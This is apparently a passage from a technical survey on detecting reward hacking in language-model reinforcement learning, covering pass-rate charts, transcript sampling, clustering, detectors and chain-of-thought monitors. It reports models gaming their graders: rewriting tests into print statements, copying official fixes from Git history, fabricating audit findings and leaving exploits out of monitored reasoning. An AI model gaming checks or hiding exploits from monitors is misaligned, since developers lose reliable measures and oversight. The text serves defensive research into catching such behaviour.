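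Some prompts deserve closer monitoring than others. Deng and colleagues used their fitted simulator to rank prompts by how strongly a rewarded hack on each one raises hacking on the rest. The task in the top-ranked prompt is to count the ways to color a grid, and the example hack returns memorized answers for three grid sizes and zero for everything else.

The main drawback of per-prompt rates is that each prompt repeats infrequently. At 16 prompts per step, going through the 992 problems in those experiments takes 62 steps. That is long enough for the exploit in the worked example to grow from one rollout in 10,000 to nearly 5 percent of rollouts. To measure more often, a developer can set aside a fixed panel of unsolved prompts and sample it every few steps. Sampling 20 prompts with 16 rollouts each every ten steps would add about 12 percent to the rollouts of a run with 256 per step.

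When a whole group passes or fails unexpectedly, the cause still needs investigation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes using separate model judges for groups with no success and for suspicious successes. The judges looked for broken environments, unclear requirements and grading failures, as well as real difficulty, in groups with no success, and checked whether suspicious solutions exploited a gap in the tests.

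### Response length, entropy and reward variance

Other curves in the training log can support or weaken a suspicion of reward exploitation. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, recommends checking response length and the spread of rewards together with entropy, which measures how varied the policy's next-token choices are. If the policy has settled on one trick, its entropy should fall, and its responses should get shorter if the trick is shorter than a legitimate solution.

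A fall in entropy is a poor warning sign by itself because entropy also falls in healthy runs, as *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) documents. *Long-MDR* (2026), a report on training research agents, therefore diagnoses a collapse only when a sustained fall in entropy coincides with a reward plateau. That rule is sensible for detecting collapse, but it would miss an exploit takeover, in which entropy falls while reward rises.

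Response length can rise or fall. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) trained coding models on rewards derived from the model's own token probabilities. Some runs collapsed into very short responses. In another, responses grew to about 8,174 tokens, close to the maximum, and accuracy fell from 15.8 percent at step 20 to 8.3 percent. An alarm on length should therefore cover both, but it can still miss a shortcut. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025), a model rewarded only for its final answer to a sequence puzzle quickly shortened its responses. Adding a format reward kept responses long, but both versions reached similar accuracy and apparently relied on comparable shortcuts.

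*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives that, for pass-or-fail rewards, the variance within a group follows the same factor $p(1-p)$ as the growth equation, where $p$ is now the prompt's pass rate. The variance is zero on an unsolved prompt, so an exploit first makes it rise. It falls back toward zero once nearly every rollout passes, but this also happens when the model learns to do the task as intended. If the reward has several parts, plotting them separately is more useful. Prime Intellect recommends looking for a hidden source of reward when the score on the stated task suddenly drops.

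### An exploit that retreats and returns

All these methods assume that exploitation starts low and rises. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found a less orderly pattern. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard LeetCode problems. Both models date from before reinforcement learning on tests became routine. The models could rewrite the test function, though no prompt told them to. Wu and Tang used the same batch size and reward as in the coding example.

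From the first step, a large share of rollouts rewrote the tests, but most of these attempts failed because the new tests contained real checks that the models' own solutions couldn't pass. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models mostly stopped rewriting tests and attempted the problems, with little success. From about step 25 they returned to rewriting, this time replacing the checks with print statements that can't fail. The pattern appeared with five random seeds for both models. By the end, Phi hacked on 99.9 percent of test problems when it had access to the test function, and Llama on 78.9 percent. Without that access, they solved 1.2 and 1.9 percent respectively, compared with 15.2 and 6.8 percent for the same models trained without the loophole.

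A pass-rate chart would show almost nothing for the first 25 steps of such a run, since a failed hack receives no more reward than any other failure. Counting attempted rewrites, which Wong and colleagues label separately, would reveal the problem at step 1. But the count then falls, and a developer could easily conclude that training had eliminated the behavior.

According to Wu and Tang, the models returned to hacking because honest reward was scarce. On easier problems, Phi kept solving honestly, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still went back to hacking. In a more direct test, they limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update. Lowering the limit in stages from 50 to 10 shortened the honest period and made both models return to hacking sooner. This is good evidence that scarcity matters, because the problems stayed the same. Wu and Tang also suggest that the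 honest period taught the models what passable output looks like, which made the later hacks better. A simpler explanation, based on the growth equation, is that real checks and print statements are two different exploits, and the one that always passes was rarer at first and took longer to spread.

Wu and Tang found a signal in the models' internal activations that closely tracked hacking. They wrote pairs of sentences about everyday situations, one in which someone takes a shortcut and one in which they do the job properly, and averaged the difference between the model's activations on the two. This gives a direction in activation space, and a rollout's score is how far its activations point that way. The average score rose with the hacking rate but stayed flat in runs without the loophole. A random hacking rollout outscored a random non-hacking one 97 percent of the time, compared with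 51 to 57 percent for similar directions for verbosity, formality and code style, where chance is 50 percent. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked hacking less well. Because the score moved together with the hacking rate, these results don't establish that it would give an earlier warning.

### Models that learn exploits slowly

Under the same conditions, Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up hacking on 79.0 and 75.2 percent of problems. The Qwen3 models that EleutherAI trained, described earlier, hacked far less. The group's test environment, djinn, pairs each flawed grading program with a secure one that serves as a hidden test, and it measures exploitation as the difference between their rewards. In one of the group's runs, this difference grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Some of the difference came from weak tests passing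 honest but buggy code rather than from hacking.

The group then fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 other types. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35 percent. Without being asked, GPT-OSS used them in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in under 5 percent. So models that are about equally able to find exploits can differ widely in how readily they use them. But this comparison comes from fine-tuning, and EleutherAI had not yet shown that GPT-OSS also picks up exploits faster in reinforcement learning.

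Exploits that a model learns gradually are harder to detect on a pass-rate chart than abrupt ones. If the gap between reward and true performance grows a fifth as fast as the reward, the chart shows a slightly better learning curve with no step.

### Smooth judge scores

The same problem is worse in judge-graded training. The twenty mild features from the earlier example together raise the average score by 0.16 over 300 steps. With a standard deviation of 0.2 and 1,024 independent rollouts, the average has a standard error of about 0.006, and the drift adds less than a tenth of that per step. If the rise is steady, the CUSUM chart with $b = 0.25$ and $h = 8.585$ still crosses its threshold in about 18 steps.

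But equally steady improvement in the advice would trigger the alarm just as quickly, and the developer expects the score to rise from the first step. Charting deviations from a fitted trend removes the real progress along with the drift. Per-prompt scores help little, because no prompts count as unsolved when the judge gives most answers between 0.4 and 0.7. If the rubric consists of yes-or-no items, a developer can chart each item's pass rate separately and may find a step there, but only when the exploit works by satisfying an item. A pleasant manner that slightly improves the judge's overall impression produces no step in any of these curves.

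## Finding anomalous samples before averages move

An exploit that one rollout in a hundred uses barely moves an average, but a person who reads that rollout may recognize it at once. If the exploit occurs in a share $p$ of rollouts and a developer reads $n$ of them at random, the chance of meeting it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If an exploit occurs in 1 percent of rollouts, a random sample of 200 transcripts has an 87 percent chance of including at least one example, but the chance drops to 18 percent if the exploit occurs in 0.1 percent. A 95 percent chance requires about $3/p$ transcripts, where $p$ is the fraction of rollouts with the exploit. That is 300 transcripts at 1 percent and 3,000 at 0.1 percent.

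In the worked example of the growth equation, the exploit reaches 0.1 percent of rollouts at step 23 and 1 percent at step 46. A developer who reads 200 random rollouts every ten steps, starting at step 10, has a 45 percent chance of finding it by step 30 and an 82 percent chance by step 40. The CUSUM chart of the pass rate raised its alarm at about step 60, so random reading can catch the exploit about twenty steps sooner. But this requires reading 800 rollouts by step 40, and the odds assume that the reader recognizes the exploit. If the reader notices only half the exploits, the chance of finding one in 200 rollouts at a 1 percent exploit rate falls from 87 to 63 percent.

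### Choosing which samples to read

An exploit that always passes makes up a larger share of passing rollouts than of all rollouts, and a still larger share of passes on prompts the policy has never solved. The table uses assumed pass rates for honest attempts of 35 percent overall (as in the coding example when hacking breaks out) and 2 percent on unsolved prompts.

| What the developer reads | Chance of meeting an exploit used in 1% of rollouts | Used in 0.1% |
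|---|---|---|
| 200 random rollouts | 87% | 18% |
| 200 passing rollouts | 99.7% | 44% |
| 20 passes on unsolved prompts | over 99.9% | 62% |

Reading twenty well-chosen transcripts is therefore more useful than reading 200 random ones. In the earlier example, where 320 of the 1,024 rollouts in each batch went to unsolved prompts, it would take about three steps to collect twenty passes on those prompts.

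Reading only selected rollouts distorts the estimate of how common an exploit is. At a true rate of 1 percent, exploits make up 2.8 percent of passing rollouts and about a third of passes on unsolved prompts. A developer who selected on passing can recover the true rate by multiplying by the pass rate, since 2.8 percent of the 36 percent that pass is 1 percent of all rollouts. Importance sampling, which deliberately makes a rare exploit more likely, relies on a similar correction. No such correction exists for transcripts that someone picked because they looked odd.

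Choosing samples by high reward also hides failed exploit attempts. In Wu and Tang's runs, a developer who read only passing rollouts would have missed most of the early test rewrites. Reading a small random sample as well helps catch these attempts.

High reward is a weaker guide to exploits when a judge gives the score. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, as in the earlier drift example. If a phrase adds 0.02 to the score and occurs in 10 percent of all answers, it occurs in about 12 percent of the top-scoring tenth, so reading the top answers hardly helps to find it. A bonus of 0.5, like the one in the medical example, is much easier to find this way. If 1 percent of answers get it, they make up about 9 percent of the top tenth.

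Developers can also use a trained detector to choose which transcripts to read. *HACKTRACE* (2026) compares several on coding rollouts. Two of its online versions have almost the same AUC (0.973 and 0.974), which is the probability that a random exploit gets a higher score than a random honest response. But at a threshold meant to flag 0.1 percent of rollouts, one caught 67 percent of the exploits and the other 17 percent. A developer with time to read only a handful of transcripts should therefore compare detectors on the transcripts they rank highest, not by AUC. These detectors also learn from labeled examples, which don't exist for an exploit nobody has seen.

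### Clustering rollouts by strategy

Clustering can reveal an exploit that nobody has described, which a model reviewing the agent's actions may miss. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which a coding agent searched a project's Git history for the official fix, the same trick that *Maco-RL* describes. The model called it "a routine investigation step" and recognized the problem only after reading a report of the exploit.

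Their tool, Hodoscope, first maps the agent's actions to points on a plane. Transcripts about the same codebase have similar text whatever the agent does, so Hodoscope splits each transcript into single actions and uses a language model to summarize the purpose of each, leaving out the details of the task. An embedding model converts the summaries into vectors, with similar meanings close together, and a projection method called t-SNE reduces the vectors to two dimensions.

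The tool then compares groups. It estimates how densely each group's points cover each part of the plane and subtracts the average density of the other groups. In a training run, the natural groups are rollouts from an early and a late checkpoint, so the difference at a point $x$ is

$$\Delta(x) = f_{\text{late}}(x) - f_{\text{early}}(x).$$

Where $\Delta$ is positive, the behavior has become more common. Hodoscope's suggested reading order favors these regions, but also points far from those already chosen, so that the reader doesn't keep seeing the same behavior.

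Zhong and colleagues compared different models, or one model on different tasks, rather than checkpoints of one run. They used three coding benchmarks, including ImpossibleBench, which contains tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. The table gives the first confirmed exploit's average position in the reading order.

| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
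| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Without density weighting | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The full method needed 6 to 23 times less reading than random order. Without density weighting, the tool looks only for variety, and it did worse than random order on all three benchmarks. Some of these averages vary a lot between repetitions, but on this evidence, looking for unusual actions seems a poor strategy unless the developer also checks which actions have become more common.

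The exploit on Commit0 was new. Agents could recover the deleted code from the project's history, and after the maintainers closed this loophole, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 percent. On SWE-bench, 79 of one model's 4,006 actions (2 percent) were searches of the history. Reading at random also finds behavior that common fairly quickly, so these tests don't show how well the method works for behavior that occurs 0.1 percent of the time.

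During a training run, a developer should also record each cluster's average reward and flag clusters that grow and score well. Suppose a cluster contains 3 of 1,024 rollouts at one checkpoint and 30 of 1,024 rollouts 23 steps later. That is far more growth than chance would produce. But if 60 percent of attempts would otherwise fail, this growth raises the pass rate by only about 1.6 points, which is roughly the standard error of the pass rate at a single step. The cluster's log-odds have risen by about 0.1 per step. If that rate continues, the cluster will contain half the rollouts in about 35 more steps.

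A cluster can also grow and score well because the model has found a good new strategy, so someone still has to read a few rollouts from each flagged cluster. The number of clusters also matters. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) represents each rollout by its gradient, which describes how training on it would change the model's weights, and divides the rollouts into two clusters. A strong language model, standing in for an expert, labels each cluster from a few examples. Two clusters may be enough when hacking is common, but when an exploit appears in 1 percent of rollouts, the clusters are more likely to differ in something like length or topic than in whether they contain the exploit.

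### What changes between early and late batches

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared early and late batches from real training. They trained Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model, to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate by message. The training cost about $30,000 and produced 6,400 transcripts. They ran a sample of the transcripts through a separate model, Gemma 3, and used a sparse autoencoder to break Gemma's internal activations into features, many of which match recognizable concepts. They then looked for features whose frequency changed over training and used a language model to group the related ones.

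The game's reward included 0.02 for each message sent. The comparison showed duplicate messages and duplicate diary entries, though diary entries earned no reward. The policy had apparently learned a general habit of repetition. A developer who looked only at actions that earn reward would have missed the duplicate diary entries.

Yan and colleagues tested their findings by showing a language model two short excerpts, one from the first five batches and one from the last five, and asking which came later. They then asked again with a finding as a hint. The hint helped significantly for 26 of 29 grouped features, 9 of 20 single features, and only 3 of 14 findings that a language model had drawn from summaries of the games. Yet the three developers who rated all the findings considered those from summaries the most helpful. Because plausible accounts of how a policy has changed are easy to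 produce, developers should check them on fresh excerpts before acting. Even a confirmed change may be harmless, such as the use of an imperial persona with royal titles, which was one of the clearest changes in these games.

Anthropic researchers applied clustering to a case where training had gone wrong. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and uncover hidden behaviors. They first tried two pointwise rewards, which score each investigation separately: a rating of how concerning the findings were, and a binary reward on models with a planted behavior. The policy learned to hack both by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established.

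Rosu and Wang had a small model write a one-paragraph summary of the strategy in each of 81,000 evaluation transcripts. They embedded and clustered the summaries, named the clusters by contrasting them with each other, and merged them into 14 strategies. The model trained on the binary reward had become aggressive and manipulative, while the one trained on the rating had moved toward pressuring models into confessions and toward outright failure.

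Pairwise rewards, in which a judge compares two investigations of the same model, were more robust. The best model trained this way converged on controlled experiments, varying one scenario after another and comparing the answers. It scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. Both the hacked models and the best one settled into a narrow range of strategies, so a growing cluster did not prove hacking in this case, and the developer had to know what the strategy was. The clustering was also used to describe the hacked models, but it was not tested as a way to raise an alarm during training.

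### Judging transcripts side by side

A language model can do much of the transcript reading, and it detects exploits better when it can compare transcripts. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested this with TRACE (Testing Reward Anomalies in Code Environments), a set of 517 coding transcripts. There is no exploit in 249 of them, and the rest cover 54 categories of exploit, from altered tests to misuse of tools. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, and three software engineers reviewed them and accepted about 81 percent.

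GPT-5.2, the best model in the test, had a detection rate of 45 percent when it judged transcripts one at a time and 63 percent when it judged them in groups. "Detection rate" here means macro F1, not the share of exploits caught. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases found, and macro F1 averages the F1 scores for exploits and clean transcripts. Flipping a coin would score about 50 percent on this set's mix of exploits and clean transcripts. A judge that never raised a false alarm would score 45 percent by catching one exploit in eight and 63 percent by catching about one in three.

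Excessive caution seems to explain some of the low scores. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms when judging one transcript at a time but missed most of the exploits, and its score rose by 34 points when it saw ten transcripts at once. Most of the improvement in naming the type of exploit came with the increase from one transcript to five. The models also did better as the share of clean transcripts rose from 25 to 90 percent. This is encouraging for early detection, although exploits in a real run may start in far fewer than 10 percent of transcripts.

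The kind of exploit mattered more. Models were fairly good at naming mechanical exploits, such as altered tests, with match scores between 0.6 and 0.95, but they scored between 0 and 0.4 on exploits that depend on meaning, such as manipulating style. They also tended to excuse an exploit if the user in the transcript had accepted it.

Newer models would probably score higher than these, which date from January 2026 or earlier, so the benefit of comparison is more informative than the scores themselves. Real training could make that benefit larger, because an exploit should stand out beside the honest attempts at the same problem in its GRPO group. An agent that searches the training logs can take over more of the reading. (*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses the name TRACE for an unrelated method, which measures how much reasoning effort an answer takes and clusters samples by that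 score to find unknown loopholes.)

### Distance from trusted behavior

Another approach measures how far the policy has moved from behavior the developer already trusts. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this in small agents with nine flawed rewards, using simulations of traffic, epidemic policy and blood glucose control, and an Atari game. In four cases, the true reward dropped sharply once the agent's model passed a certain size. For example, when the reward was the average speed of cars on a highway, small models learned to merge a car into the traffic, but larger ones avoided slowing the other cars by stopping it on the ramp, so it never arrived.

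Pan and colleagues proposed an anomaly detection task called Polynomaly because earlier trends gave little warning of such drops. Given one trusted policy, a detector must decide whether another policy is acceptable. Their detectors compared the probabilities the two policies assigned to actions in the same situations. The AUC ranged from 45 to 89 percent, where 50 percent is chance, and every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one of the five tasks. These figures are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 policies, but they show that distance from a trusted policy can be a poor sign of whether another policy has gone wrong.

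For language models with a learned reward model, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, measured distance inside the reward model. A reward model converts a response into an internal vector and then converts the vector into a score. InfoRM learns a vector that retains what predicts human preferences and discards the rest, by maximizing

$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y).$$

Here $X$ is the response, $S$ is the vector and $Y$ is the human preference. Mutual information, $I$, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the model compresses.

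The detector built on InfoRM is the Cluster Separation Index. It groups the vectors of the policy's responses into clusters $C_i$, finds the distance $d_i$ from each cluster's center to the nearest response from the starting model, and adds the distances weighted by cluster size:

$$\text{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i|\, d_i.$$

If 190 of 200 responses form a cluster at distance 0.2 and the other 10 form one at distance 5, the small cluster contributes 50 of the index's total of 88. A small group of responses can therefore raise the index if it is far enough away. When Miao and colleagues trained a policy with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. They list the index's delay and the need to generate responses to test prompts as limitations.

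Its successor, from Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, drops the clusters and tests each response separately. It uses the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu),$$

where $s$ is the response's vector, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the starting model's vectors. A small move counts as large if it is in a direction in which the starting model's responses hardly vary. If those vectors follow a normal distribution, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, so the detector can calculate how unlikely each distance is. A response counts as an outlier if its probability is below a cutoff such as 1 percent. The share of outliers is the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, or MOP.

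With that cutoff, about 1 percent of the starting model's responses are outliers. An exploit in 1 percent of rollouts would roughly double the MOP if all the rollouts containing the exploit were outliers. In a sample of 200 responses, that means about four outliers instead of two, which could easily be chance, but in a sample of 2,000 it means about forty instead of twenty, which is a clear signal.

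Miao and colleagues tested the measure on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With ordinary reward models, the MOP stayed low early in training and later rose sharply. Stopping a run on this signal gave a better model than training to the end, even with a KL penalty. This is evidence that the signal can come before most of the damage, though it doesn't show how many steps of warning a developer would get.

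The method has a narrow range of use because outliers in an ordinary reward model's vectors did not reliably correspond to hacking. A developer therefore has to train an InfoRM model, even if only for monitoring. A judge that works from a written rubric doesn't supply suitable vectors either. In the 2025 experiments, Euclidean distance, which the older index uses, separated hacked from normal responses poorly.

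The labels are a further weakness. GPT-4 marked a response as hacked if it was severely repetitive, overcautious or off topic. Failures this obvious probably look different from normal answers. Sound medical advice that ends with needless reassurance meets none of these criteria, so the results are weak evidence that the MOP would detect gradual drift.

### A single act or a change of style

Clustering works well when an exploit is a single, distinct action. For example, responses that overwrite run_tests() share a feature that honest solutions lack, so they can form their own cluster. After reading a few of them, the developer can search every earlier rollout for the same function definition to find when the exploit first appeared.

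A change of style across all samples may not create a new cluster. When twenty mild features spread through a policy's answers, the points as a whole shift toward regions that early answers rarely reached. Better advice would also shift them, so a shift alone doesn't show exploitation. Summaries can hide the change entirely, because a summary such as "advises the patient to see a doctor" omits the soothing closing. To detect the change, the developer has to ask for summaries that describe an answer's style as well as its purpose, or count individual features as Yan and colleagues did.

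The sampling problem is then much easier, because the features are common. If a phrase goes from 10 percent of answers to 50 percent, a hundred early and a hundred late answers will contain about 10 and 50 examples, which is far too large a difference to be chance. It is harder to decide whether the change is an exploit. One test is to add the phrase to answers that lack it and have the judge score both versions. If the difference between paired scores has a standard deviation of 0.1, 200 pairs are enough to detect an average gain of 0.02, since the standard error is about 0.007. If the score rises when the advice hasn't changed, the judge is rewarding the phrase itself. But the test has to be repeated for every feature, and it can't show whether the advice has become worse in the meantime.

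## Monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activations

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text can contain a plan for an exploit that isn't apparent from the answer. For example, code that returns a fixed value for one particular input could be a clumsy way of handling an edge case, but if the model wrote in its reasoning that the tests check only this input, the code is almost certainly an exploit. Similarly, the coding agent that searched a project's Git history looked innocent to a model that saw only the action. A line of reasoning about finding the official fix would have made the exploit clear.

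A chain-of-thought monitor is a separate language model that reads the policy's reasoning and checks it for signs of exploitation. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues introduced the approach in 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, where they applied it to an agent working on coding tasks. According to the summary in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, this monitor outperformed monitors that looked only at outcomes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that the monitor doesn't necessarily have to be as good at coding as the agent, and that reasoning can reveal an attempted exploit even when the attempt fails. Failed attempts matter for early warning because they can be common long before any exploit earns reward, as in Wu and Tang's runs.

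### Building and scoring a monitor

The monitor's prompt contains the task, the policy's reasoning and a list of things to check. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, the list has six questions, including whether the reasoning is logical and whether the model changed its answer because of information from outside the question. The monitor writes a short analysis and ends with one of three verdicts: genuine, hacking or unclear. Because the verdicts are fixed, a program can count them at each training step.

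To score a monitor, a developer needs labels that don't depend on anyone's reading of the reasoning. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, obtained them by training models in pairs. One copy learned from the intended reward and the other from a flawed one, with identical prompts. One of their scores is

$$\text{TPR} \times \text{TNR},$$

where TPR is the share of rollouts from the flawed-reward model that the monitor flags, and TNR is the share of rollouts from the control model that it leaves alone. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and so does one that flags nothing. If it flags 85 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second, it scores $0.85 \times 0.70$, or about 0.60.

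Their other score measures how well a monitor catches individual hacks, adjusting for those that would have happened anyway. On a coding task, one model hacked in 67 percent of rollouts after training on the flawed reward, while its control hacked in 15 percent. The flawed reward therefore accounts for $(67-15)/67$, or 78 percent, of the hacks, and a monitor that flags 78 percent of the hacks gets the maximum score for catching them.

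A monitor's recall, the share of exploits it catches, also affects its lead time. While an exploit is rare, the growth equation multiplies its share by about $e^k$ per step. A monitor with recall $R$ therefore needs about

$$\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{1}{R}$$

extra steps before it raises as many correct flags per step as a perfect monitor. With $k = 0.1$, a recall of 90 percent costs one step, 50 percent costs seven, and 18 percent costs seventeen. Even a poor monitor can thus give a useful warning of a fast-growing exploit, provided that it raises few false alarms and its recall stays constant as the exploit spreads.

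### Reasoning that leaves the exploit out

A recall of 18 percent is what Yan and Hewitt found on average, although they never trained any model against a monitor. They used three open models, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Nano, on three tasks:

- In the length task, the prompt sets a word limit, but the flawed reward goes to answers that exceed it.
- In the judging task, the model compares two responses that people liked equally, and the flawed reward favors whichever came from Gemini over the one from Claude.
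- In the coding task, the flawed reward goes to programs that pass some of the tests but not all.

By the end of training, the models hacked in at least 93 percent of rollouts on the first two tasks and at least 59 percent on the coding task. Their reasoning was mostly about the stated task. In the length task, a model could reason about staying within the limit and then write three times that length. In the judging task, the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response. In some coding runs, the reasoning was reduced to phrases such as "Output code".

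A stronger monitor helped little. When Yan and Hewitt replaced gpt-4.1-mini with the stronger gpt-5.6-luna, the two scores rose by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average, and the new monitor caught no more hacks in the judging task. It did better when the reasoning contained a draft of the program, which it could check for mistakes, or a long list of topics that suggested an overlong answer, but often the reasoning didn't contain the information it needed.

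These tasks are unusually hard for a monitor. The prompt doesn't reveal the flaw in the reward, so the models could learn the rewarded behavior by trial and error without needing to reason about the flaw. An agent that looks for a leftover build directory has to plan several actions, and some of that planning is likely to appear in its reasoning. The 18 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how well monitors catch such exploits. It is more relevant to judges with undocumented preferences, which a policy can also learn to satisfy without reasoning about them.

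An experiment in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* supports this distinction. The experimenters leaked the answers to mathematics problems, either directly or as expressions that took one to three steps to evaluate. A 72-billion-parameter monitor caught the exploit when the model had to do enough calculation to use the leak, but did poorly when the model could just copy the answer. The model learned to exploit the direct leak fastest, within a few training steps, so in this setting the developer had the least time to react to one of the exploits that were hardest to see in the reasoning.

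Yan and Hewitt also tried to make the reasoning more informative. They gave a language model rollouts from the same run that had received different rewards and asked it to describe what the reward favored. Of its eight descriptions, they kept the one that most improved the untrained model's reward when added to the prompt. The method needs no prior knowledge of the flaw, yet the chosen description for the judging task correctly stated that the reward favored Gemini's responses regardless of quality. They then trained a new model with the description in half of its prompts. The monitor's recall rose from 18 to 85 percent on average, but it also raised more false alarms on correctly trained models, especially in the judging task.

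The description may be more useful than the retraining to a developer watching a run. Yan and Hewitt generated it after training, from samples they had collected every ten steps, but a developer could do the same during training. This would probably work less well before the exploit appears in the samples, because the rewards would then contain little evidence of the flaw.

### When training puts pressure on the reasoning

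Training a policy against a monitor tends to make the monitor less informative, as Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. Google has published figures from a small training run that applied optimization pressure directly to the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name. During training, hacking-related terms became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

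If the 26 percent rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Of these, unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell from about 89 to 80. A monitor that caught every openly discussed hack and no others would have shown hacking falling by a tenth when it had risen by a quarter. Counting suspicious words would have been even more misleading.

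In a comparable run where the grader had no access to the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the decline, though this is only one comparison. Developers using a chain-of-thought monitor as an alarm should check that no grader in the training loop has access to the reasoning. If one does, a drop in how often the monitor flags hacking is not evidence that hacking is declining.

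### Exploits that begin by accident

Even without such pressure, a model's reasoning may reveal little about an exploit while the exploit is still rare. EleutherAI found evidence of this in a study that aimed to detect a growing tendency to hack before any hacking was visible. The group used about 1,200 coding problems in its djinn environment and added a hint to each problem explaining how to exploit its grading program. It then fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on some types of exploit and measured how often successive checkpoints used ten other types.

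The group used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, in which the model would have to find the exploits itself. They chose it because it needed few enough resources for many experiments and gave a more predictable learning curve.

Because plain sampling needs so many rollouts to find a rare exploit, EleutherAI tried importance sampling. It wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning for it, using text that makes an exploit more likely, let the model continue, and then corrected for the intervention:

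$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}.$$

Here $E_i$ is 1 if rollout $i$ contains an exploit and 0 otherwise, and $y_i$ is the prefix, or beginning, of the rollout's reasoning. $p(y_i)$ is the probability that the model would have written this prefix itself, and $q(y_i)$ is the prefix's probability under the source that supplied it. If the source is 1,000 times more likely than the model to write a prefix, an exploit that follows it counts as one thousandth of an exploit.

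A good prefix has to lead to exploits and still be something the model might plausibly write. EleutherAI's method for producing such prefixes, reasoning interpolation, starts by fine-tuning a copy of the model, called the donor, to answer questions with exploits and no reasoning. When the donor was allowed to reason, about a third of its attempts were successful exploits, and the reasoning in them generally stated the intention to exploit. Because the fine-tuning did not train the reasoning directly, its style stayed close to the original model's.

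When given the donor's first 100 words as a prefix, the earliest checkpoint exploited the grader 18.6 percent of the time. The rate was 3.8 percent with prefixes from a donor based on a different model, Qwen 3 8B, and 0.9 percent with prefixes written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. A comparison with plain sampling shows that the estimates were still badly wrong early in training.

| Checkpoint | Exploit rate by plain sampling | Importance-sampling estimate |
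|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 0.0000003% |
| 6 | 0.30% | 0.005% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0.000005% |
| 25 | 1.1% | 0.031% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| 76 | 35% | 140% |
| 228 | 61% | 110% |

At the first three checkpoints, the estimates are too low by a factor of 100 to 100,000. Later estimates exceed 100 percent, which is impossible for a probability and shows how strongly a few heavily weighted samples can affect the result. The method comes close to the true rate only when exploits are already common enough to find by plain sampling. A tiny estimate therefore doesn't prove that a run is safe.

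The formula is correct on average, but a limited sample gives too low an estimate if it misses the prefixes that most often lead to exploits. EleutherAI's prefixes mentioned exploiting the grader from the start. To see whether real exploits began that way, the group searched the reasoning in those exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". No such word appeared in three of the four exploits at checkpoint 6 (75 percent), 35 of 56 at checkpoint 15 (62.5 percent), and 32 of 192 at checkpoint 44 (16.7 percent). Four exploits are too few to say much, but the margin of error for the 56 at checkpoint 15 is only about 13 percentage points.

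When these words appeared, they often came late in the reasoning. Their median first appearance was 74 percent of the way through at checkpoint 15 and 41 percent at checkpoint 44. According to EleutherAI, the exploits looked accidental at first, because ordinary reasoning happened to end in code that fooled the grader, and began to look deliberate later.

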